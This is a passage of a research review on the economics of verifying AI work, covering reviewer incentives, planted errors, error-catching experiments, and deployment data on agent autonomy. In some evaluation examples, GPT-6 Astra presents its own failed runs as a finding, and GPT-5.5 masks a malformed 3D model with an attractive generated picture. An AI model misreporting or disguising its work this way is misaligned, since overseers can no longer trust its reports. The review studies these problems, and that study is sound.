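The finished work therefore contains errors at the same rate, 0.85 percent, in both cases. When the AI improves, the reviewer spends less time checking, which cancels the gain in accuracy. The finished work improves only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85 percent and checking stops. The constant error rate depends on the assumed search pattern, and it did not hold when Lijo tested other patterns.

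To stop checking safely, a firm needs to know how often its AI is wrong. Lijo calculates that 352 audited drafts in a row must be free of errors before a firm can be 95 percent confident that its AI's error rate is below 0.85 percent. For the tax firm's threshold of 3.75 percent, the same formula gives 79 returns, or about two days of ordinary reviews. The audits would have to be more thorough than ordinary reviews, which miss a fifth of the errors.

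The number of audits does not depend on how many returns the agents produce. For steady, routine work, the human time per item can become very small as volume grows, so human checking limits output much less. But the evidence covers only the kind of work the firm audited. After a new version of the AI or a change in tax law, the firm has to start the audits again.

Trusting the AI too much looks like a gain in productivity at first. Suppose a reviewer in Lijo's example believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does. If the AI is wrong at least 8.5 percent of the time, she saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less. But the total per task, including the later damage, is 33.5 minutes higher than if she had known the true rate.

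### Why vigilance costs more as AI errs less

The discussion so far assumes that reviewers do the checks the firm pays for. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, examine what happens when a firm cannot see how carefully its reviewers check the AI's work. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets almost the same results as a careful one. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

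Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If a firm pays a fixed amount for each correct item, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate.

Suppose the tax firm's reviewer would want 3 dollars for the effort of checking a return carefully, and she gets a bonus for every return that turns out to be correct. Checking carefully raises her chance of the bonus by 0.8 times the error rate p. To be worth her effort, the bonus must be at least 75 dollars at a 5 percent error rate, 375 dollars at 1 percent, and 3,750 dollars at 0.1 percent. The firm would pay it for almost every return, since almost every return is correct. Yet at a 5 percent error rate, a careful check prevents an average loss of only 20 dollars.

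Yin and colleagues show that no payment rule based only on accuracy solves the problem if the firm cannot take money back from reviewers. More complicated rules might slow the rise in pay, but pay still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The firm might delay using the AI, let it work alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had earlier modelled the same tension between better AI and human effort.

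As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to find. Suppose the tax firm inserts an error into 5 percent of returns and pays the reviewer 75 dollars for each planted error she corrects. Looking carefully now earns her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 75 = 3 dollars per return, however rarely the AI makes mistakes. The scheme costs the firm 3 dollars per return instead of 75. It works only if the reviewer cannot tell planted errors from real ones, and the firm must remove any planted errors she misses.

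These models may exaggerate the problem, because some reviewers are careful out of professional pride or fear of losing their jobs. Wharton doubts that professional norms are enough. Pay also cannot prevent tiredness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention, and that relying on AI weakens the skills they need to oversee it. Experiments are needed to show how well people actually check AI.

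### Cheap automation and expensive verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the problem to a whole economy. They argue that human verification, not intelligence, will limit growth once AI agents can do most work. Their model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × T / S.

Here, i is how hard the task is to automate, and K combines compute with the knowledge that AI can use. In the formula for verification, w is an expert's pay, S is the expert's experience and T is how long it takes for the outcome to become known. T may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a bad investment in a start-up.

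Firms automate a task when this costs less than a worker's wage. Tasks therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether they are cheaper to automate and whether firms can afford to verify them.

| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a worker** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **AI costs more than a worker** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

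Doubling compute (K) halves the cost of automating every task but does not make human checks any cheaper. As compute grows, tasks therefore move from the bottom row to the top row but stay in the same column. Tasks that were already too expensive to verify end up in the runaway risk zone, where firms can profit from AI work that nobody checks.

Firms are more likely to accept this risk when other people bear the losses. If the tax firm's clients bear 400 of the 500 dollars that each error costs, a check at a 5 percent error rate saves the firm only 4 dollars. The check costs 15 dollars, so the firm will skip it, even though it would prevent 20 dollars of losses in total. Catalini and colleagues favour liability rules and insurance that make firms bear these losses.

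The model also predicts that verification will become more expensive over time. People learn to judge work by doing that work themselves, often as junior staff, and AI is taking over many of those junior tasks. In the simpler version of the model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If that time falls by 60 percent, experience eventually falls by 60 percent too, and each check costs 2.5 times as much. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data for the next AI.

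Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their account of lost training, but it does not show whether reviewers are getting worse.

The paper says that verification strictly caps the value an economy can get from AI, but its equations do not imply this. They combine human steering and verified AI work into effective labour:

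effective labour = (human steering)^(1−α) × (human routine work + s × AI labour)^α,

where s is the share of AI labour that people can afford to verify. If α is one half and AI does nearly all the routine work, 100 times as much AI labour raises effective labour about tenfold, with no extra human time. This is possible because s depends on which kinds of task are affordable to verify, not on how many items people have to review. The hours in the tax firm's ceiling are missing from the model.

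The conclusion that verification will remain a human bottleneck also depends partly on how the paper defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable enough to automate, such as a test that a program must pass, the paper reclassifies it as routine work, so only checks that still need a human count as verification. How much of this work will remain is an open question, and it matters for growth because even a small human task can limit overall output.

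### Making checks cheaper

Automated tests reduce the need for human review. If the tax firm had software that caught 70 percent of the errors, only about 1.6 percent of the returns that passed would still be wrong. A human check would then prevent an average loss of 6 dollars, less than the 15 dollars it costs.

The tests need to be independent of the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44 percent of the problems, according to an outside test. Even a good test finds only the kinds of error its designers thought of, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch or more expensive.

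AI can also help people review. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says anything that makes inspection faster or easier for people will improve results. In the ceiling formula, halving the time per review doubles the output one reviewer can approve.

Letting AI do the whole review is more controversial. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it is checking. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4 percent. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI reviewers miss nearly the same errors as the AI they check, but do not measure the overlap.

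As Naito objects, someone would also have to verify the AI reviewer, but people can do this by auditing a sample of its decisions, which takes far less time than reviewing every item.

AI reviewers may also need accurate information about the work they check. Lijo had an AI model check briefs, each containing nine figures, that another AI had written from company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer an error rate for the writer that was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it was given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment was small and used one reviewing model.

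Firms can also limit the damage that an unchecked agent can do, for example by restricting its access and making its actions reversible, which lowers L in the rule for when to check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for such safeguards in 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. It found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37, but of ways to recover from a mistake in only 2. Firms may have safeguards that they do not describe in public, but a record of an agent's actions helps less if nobody can undo them.

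Machine-checked proof is the most complete way around the limit that human checking puts on output. Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. The method matters most when a proof is too long for people to read, because a computer can still check it. If an AI wrote a proof of 10 million lines, a person who spent five seconds on each line and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost seven years to read it.

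People still have to confirm that the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians intend, and that the checking software is sound. But the statement is usually short, even when the proof is long, and the same software can check any number of proofs. An AI could therefore produce far more mathematics than people could read, and people could still know it was correct.

Catalini and colleagues accept that verification is easy in such cases, and Naito's argument does not cover work that a machine can check. Most work, however, has no complete formal definition of a correct result. Software can check the arithmetic in a tax return and apply any rules written as code, but it cannot prove that the client declared all their income.

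## What experiments show about people working with and checking AI

Most experiments on AI at work compare people who are given an AI system with people who aren't, so they measure the effect of access to AI. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to give everyone the same AI and vary how much of its work people direct, approve or check. Few have done this, so most of the experimental evidence on autonomy is indirect.

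### Early experiments with assistive AI

The best-known study of assistive AI is *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, first released in 2023. It covers 5,172 customer-support workers at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

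Workers with the AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled workers gained the most, at 34 percent in the 2023 version of the paper. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The study varied only whether workers had access to the AI, and a person still answered every customer. In the customer-service example with three arrangements, a 15 percent gain would take a worker from 48 queries a day to about 55. A worker who only approves replies could handle 240.

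Early trials with programmers also varied only whether participants had access to AI. According to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, developers in one experiment finished a short task in 55.8 percent less time with AI. In randomised trials with a total of 4,867 developers at three firms, those with AI completed about 26 percent more tasks. The review also describes a study in which people with AI help wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. A count of finished tasks can therefore overstate the gain, because it doesn't measure quality.

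### When a person makes the AI's answers worse

Some older experiments did test AI working alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each one measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The gap with the better of the two was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23), which is small by convention. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, misread this result as showing that people and AI together do worse than either alone.

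Suppose an AI reads 100 medical scans and gets 90 right, while a doctor working alone would get 80 right. The doctor reviews the AI's answers, corrects four of its ten mistakes and wrongly overrules nine of its correct answers. Together they get 85 right, which is more than the doctor alone but fewer than the AI alone.

Combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people outperformed the AI, but a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Combinations also did worse on decisions, such as diagnosing a disease, than on creating content.

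Comparing a person working with AI to the AI alone comes close to varying autonomy, since the same AI answers either with or without a person who can change its answer. The experiments measured the quality of the answers, not the labour that went into them. Equally good answers would therefore favour letting the AI decide alone, because the person's time costs money. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who lowers it slightly may still be worth having if she catches the most expensive ones. In most of these experiments, the AI made a single prediction rather than carrying out a long task, as an agent does.

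### Programmers with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Even without this checking, the tasks would have taken about 8 percent longer with AI than without it. Checking was therefore not the main reason for the slowdown, and skipping it would have let more bad code through.

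In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the following estimates.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

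Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI on half their tasks, and the trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

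Time also became harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and did not know how much time to record. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking it, the task takes an hour from start to finish but only ten minutes of human time. A trial that records only the hour would miss most of the benefit of letting an agent work by itself, because that benefit depends on how much human time the task takes.

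Both METR trials varied access to AI. Developers who could use it decided for themselves how closely to supervise it.

Suproteem Sarkar's *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025) comes closer to testing autonomy. Sarkar studied organisations that already used Cursor, an AI code editor, when its developer made an agent the default way to generate code. Earlier features mainly completed or edited code as the programmer typed, while the agent could plan and carry out a whole change. These organisations merged 39 percent more code changes into their projects than organisations that did not use Cursor. The share of changes they had to undo was not noticeably larger, and the average change was about the same size as before.

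The study was not a randomised trial, and the two groups of organisations may have differed in other ways. It covers programmers who already had assistive AI and could now hand over larger pieces of work. People still gave the agent its instructions and decided what to merge, so the results don't show what happens when they stop checking its work.

### An AI agent in place of a colleague

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The agent could send messages, edit text and generate images in the same workspace as its human partner.

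In the first version of the paper, people who worked with an AI agent produced 60 percent more per person than people in teams of two. They also wrote better text, but the teams of two people made better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, with about five million views in total, ads from both kinds of team performed about equally well.

Although mixed teams produced more per person, one person working with an agent made only four fifths as many advertisements as two people working together. Whether that is worthwhile for the employer depends on the cost of the agent and on whether the second person has other useful work.

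The experiment varied who people worked with but did not include agents making advertisements alone, so it cannot show how much the person working with an agent contributed.

### Comparing more and less supervision

The clearest tests of autonomy compare the same agent with and without human help. *CowPilot* (Faria Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested a web-browsing agent that a person could pause, correct or take over from. On tasks from five common websites, the agent and a person together succeeded 95 percent of the time, more often than the agent did alone. The person carried out only 15.2 percent of the steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several other systems that also did better with human help than on their own.

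A small amount of human work can therefore be very valuable when an agent often gets stuck. But the person spends more time than their share of the steps suggests, because they also have to watch the agent to know when to step in. Someone who watches all of a ten-minute task spends ten minutes on it, even if they click only once.

In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams of people worked with AI on a research problem, and a fully autonomous system then worked on the same problem in the time that remained. The system produced a complete draft without help. Nobody independently scored the quality of its draft or of the teams' work, so the exercise does not show whether people improved the result. The paper does not treat the autonomous run as a control condition. It also notes that the run left the checking to later readers, so some of the human time the run appeared to save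 may have shifted to them.

Simulations can compare ways of supervising AI more cheaply than experiments with people. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) replaces the employees who supervise AI with AI models playing 14 kinds of worker. In one part of the study, each simulated worker does the same 15 tasks twice under each of two objectives, for 420 planned runs per objective. Such a test can show how a rule for supervising AI works if people follow it, but it is less informative about whether real people would get tired, trust the AI too much or stop reading.

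Better tools can also let one person supervise more agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested how people managed several programming agents at once, with and without a system for monitoring them. With the system, they completed an average of 5.69 tasks instead of 4.19, and ran up to 3.25 agents at a time instead of 2.31. The system raised what Olsen and Wood call fan-out, and output rose by about a third. This supports the claim that human attention limits output, but the agents still depended on their supervisors, so the experiment did not test what happens without that attention.

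### How many errors people catch

The value of checking depends on how many errors people find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with its existing display. The other two compared ways of presenting the agent's work to reviewers. None of the studies varied the agent's autonomy.

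In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, take over its browser and approve important actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 attempts that reached an answer were wrong. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, so this is not a typical failure rate. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, it could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

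The second study tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a mistake in one of its steps, such as a search with the wrong date.

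For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list and linked each item to the evidence for it. New participants judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new interface, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
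| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch more errors. Its small gain in accuracy (a Hedges' g of 0.18) came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People found errors about 15 percent faster (−0.65), but the confidence interval includes zero. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (0.85), which could lead them to check less in future.

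In both conditions, participants caught about 54 percent of the errors. If the tax firm's reviewer caught 54 percent instead of 80, the error rate at which a check pays for itself would rise from 3.75 to about 5.5 percent.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports even lower success with errors that are hard to see. In the study, 36 people each oversaw an agent on six tasks, two with an obvious defect, two with a hidden one and two with none. Participants resolved the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39 percent overall. The researchers randomised which tasks came in which round, so the improvement was not simply due to easier tasks. People who often gave AI long tasks at work did no better than people who rarely did.

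Neither set of experiments had a condition in which the agent's work went out without review.

### How much correction unsupervised work needs

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested how well six models could do its staff's work without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave the models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another.

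*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22 percent of runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer who read only its conclusions could easily have believed that finding.

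In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models, and none met its standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. If firms use AI to review AI, a model that overrates its own work may approve it too easily.

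When a model scores 82 percent, people may have to do more or less than 18 percent of the work. The model may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, or it may have made a cluttered chart that a person can fix in minutes. Epoch measured how good the work was, but not how long its staff would need to correct it, and that time determines how much labour AI saves.

For some tasks, AI output already needs little correction. Before the October test, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this chart-making.

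The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a wider range of work, using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. When the index launched in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a standard clients would accept. Scale AI, which helped create the index, found that 45.6 percent of the failed submissions were of poor quality and 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed.

Eight months later, the figure had reached 16 percent, The Decoder reported in 2026. Better models may not explain the whole increase, because the newer agents could also operate graphical programs directly and revise their work after a second AI agent criticised it. This arrangement is still fully autonomous, since no person takes part before the work is finished. Even with AI review, most projects fell short of a professional standard.

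An example in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows why such work needs careful checking. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a picture of that model. The 3D model was malformed, but GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, so a client who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem. The Center built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, but concluded that the index still needs human judges.

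In both tests, AI worked alone, with no matching condition in which people supervised it. The results show how often unsupervised work falls short, but not how much human time it would take to fix.

### Why results from 2025 may not hold

AI systems have improved quickly since most of these experiments. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-4o in their second study and GPT-5 in their third, while Epoch's November test used models several generations newer. METR's estimates moved from a slowdown to a probable speedup within a year. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects these figures are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Developers in its first trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

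Better AI changes how much human oversight helps, as well as how fast work gets done. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, human–AI combinations did better than people alone on tasks where people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was more accurate. If that pattern still holds, reviewers will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI becomes more accurate than they are. It may not hold for agents, because their reviewers can often check the work by opening a file or running a program instead of guessing which of two answers is right.

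The results on how well people check AI may stay valid longer, since human attention does not improve with each new model. They may even overstate how well people catch errors. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge them. Reviewers of a more accurate AI encounter far fewer errors.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Their pay did not change, so the effect of rarity adds to the incentive problem that Yin and colleagues describe.

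### A trial that would isolate autonomy

An experiment on autonomy would give every group the same model, tools and compute budget. One group might direct the AI throughout, another might approve each finished item, a third might check only the riskiest tenth, and a fourth would release the AI's work unchecked. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams, because a reviewer who handled both supervised and unsupervised work would have more time for the supervised items, which would improve them and blur the comparison.

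Each team should have the same number of staff hours and more tasks than it can finish. Most existing trials instead measure how long people take to finish a fixed set of tasks. In the model of Ide and Talamàs, autonomy raises output mainly because AI does tasks that nobody had time for, and a trial with a fixed set of tasks cannot show that gain. The AI working alone would also need a limit on compute, since otherwise its output would depend mostly on how much hardware the researchers bought.

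The main results would be the amount of acceptable work and the human time spent on it, including later repairs. The people judging quality should not know which group produced an item, because they may otherwise look harder for mistakes in work they know nobody has checked.

Such trials need to be larger when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the tax firm's AI gets 5 percent of returns wrong, and human review reduces this to 1 percent. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 280 returns in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the AI gets only 1 percent wrong and review reduces this to 0.2 percent, they would need about 1,460 in each group. Assigning whole teams would raise these numbers, because returns from the same team tend to resemble one another.

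METR is considering several changes to its trials, such as higher pay, fixed tasks and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The trials would still compare working with AI to working without it. A trial comparing degrees of AI autonomy would avoid METR's main recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI, but firms might refuse to release unchecked work. Researchers could hold that work back and have experts grade it, but they would learn only how many errors it contained, not how much damage those errors would have done.

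## What happens where AI is deployed with less supervision

Companies already run AI with very different amounts of supervision. They tend to reduce it first where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and the AI itself usually improves over the same months. Data from real use can show how much autonomy people grant and what happens afterwards, but they rarely show how much of any gain came from autonomy and how much from better AI.

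### How much autonomy users grant

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That saves time only if they don't watch closely throughout, and the study didn't measure how much time they spent watching.

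Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. To some extent, it asks for help when it is stuck, like the agents in Ide and Talamàs's model. However, Anthropic could not tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that AI agents took through its API, which lets businesses' own software call Claude. About 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, probably in part because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical. The true rates of human involvement may be lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where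 there was none. Nearly half the actions were in software development, where people can test the result by running it. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking takes more effort.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides use into automation and augmentation. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input. In practice, the category covers single instructions, such as a request to translate a document, and feedback loops, in which the user keeps asking for changes. Feedback loops take human time in every round, so the automated share overstates how much work Claude does alone.

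In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through the API as automated, compared with about 50 percent of use on its chat website. In the March 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use had risen slightly on both since earlier editions, so better models had not simply led people to hand over more. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes an August 2026 study of roughly 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. Those people may still have checked the results carefully.

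The June edition also rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 for "none" to 5 for "extreme". Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated the same kinds of task more fully in Claude Code. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when the conversations used the same model, Sonnet, so the product affects autonomy separately from the model's ability. The ratings don't cover what happens after the session, and someone who sends one prompt may spend an hour rewriting the post.

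People also stay more involved when the work is more valuable. In tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in tasks from the worst-paid third, but users took 1.53 times as many turns. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

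### Why more code is not the same as more output

Software firms have gone furthest in letting AI do the work. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its code in September. From July to September, the average amount of code per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of the code goes into use without human rework.

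A few months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the increase at eightfold for the second quarter of 2026 and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It is hard to believe that engineers then became more than five times as productive in a single quarter. The two figures may count different things, since the earlier one covers only code that engineers merged into the company's codebase. People probably also ask for much more code when getting it takes them almost no time.

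Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one, a common baseline in economics, her output is the square root of her code multiplied by the square root of her other work. Eight times as much code makes her 2.8 times as productive, and 45 times as much makes her 6.7 times as productive. If every project instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double her output, because she can at most double the time she spends on other work, and code beyond twice the old amount adds nothing. AI may also use more lines than a person would for the same function, which would lower these figures.

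Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts this kind of gain, in which AI does a job that nobody had time for. But valuing the fixes at four years of an engineer's pay would be an exaggeration, because Anthropic would presumably have assigned someone to them already if they had been worth that much.

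The surge extends well beyond one company. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits, or saved changes to programs, in 2025. By mid-2026, it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Each commit adds to the count whether or not anyone uses the result.

### The queue for code review

As Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, which is consistent with the oversight ceiling. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can join the codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, the company found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

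Those bugs had already got past skilled engineers, so a reviewer that catches a third of them adds real protection, though it would still have missed the rest. Anthropic credits the code in the test to its engineers, so the test doesn't address Catalini and colleagues' objection that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of an AI author.

Engineers seem to correct Claude less often than they used to. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. By May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded, and a session counts as a success only if the engineer didn't have to correct the agent. The most likely explanation is that better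 models needed less help, so these figures cannot show that reducing supervision improved the work.

### Faster AI research with people still in charge

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a way to track how much of the company's research AI performs. Its scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

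According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. So a person still supervises even where Claude leads, and the work is more like that of the customer-service agent whose replies need approval than that of the agent nobody checks.

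METR has since examined whether all this AI use speeds up progress. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured output by how fast Anthropic's models improve on a combined index of benchmarks, a better guide to research productivity than lines of code. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

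METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which would mean that AI by itself made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

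The company's other figures show much larger increases than the pace of progress does. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports an 86-fold rise in quarterly revenue. The revenue row below shows this rise divided by the growth in headcount from 940 to 5,300.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, July–September 2026 | More than 45 times | 2024 |
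| Quarterly revenue per employee, July–September 2026 | About 15 times | October–December 2024 |
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity, October 2026 | About 12 times | Working without AI |
| Pace of model improvement | 1.9 times | Before October 2025 |

The periods differ, and revenue depends mostly on how many customers want Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the employees' estimates come from informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Still, it makes sense that a researcher's work would speed up more than the company's progress, because experiments also need compute and take time to run.

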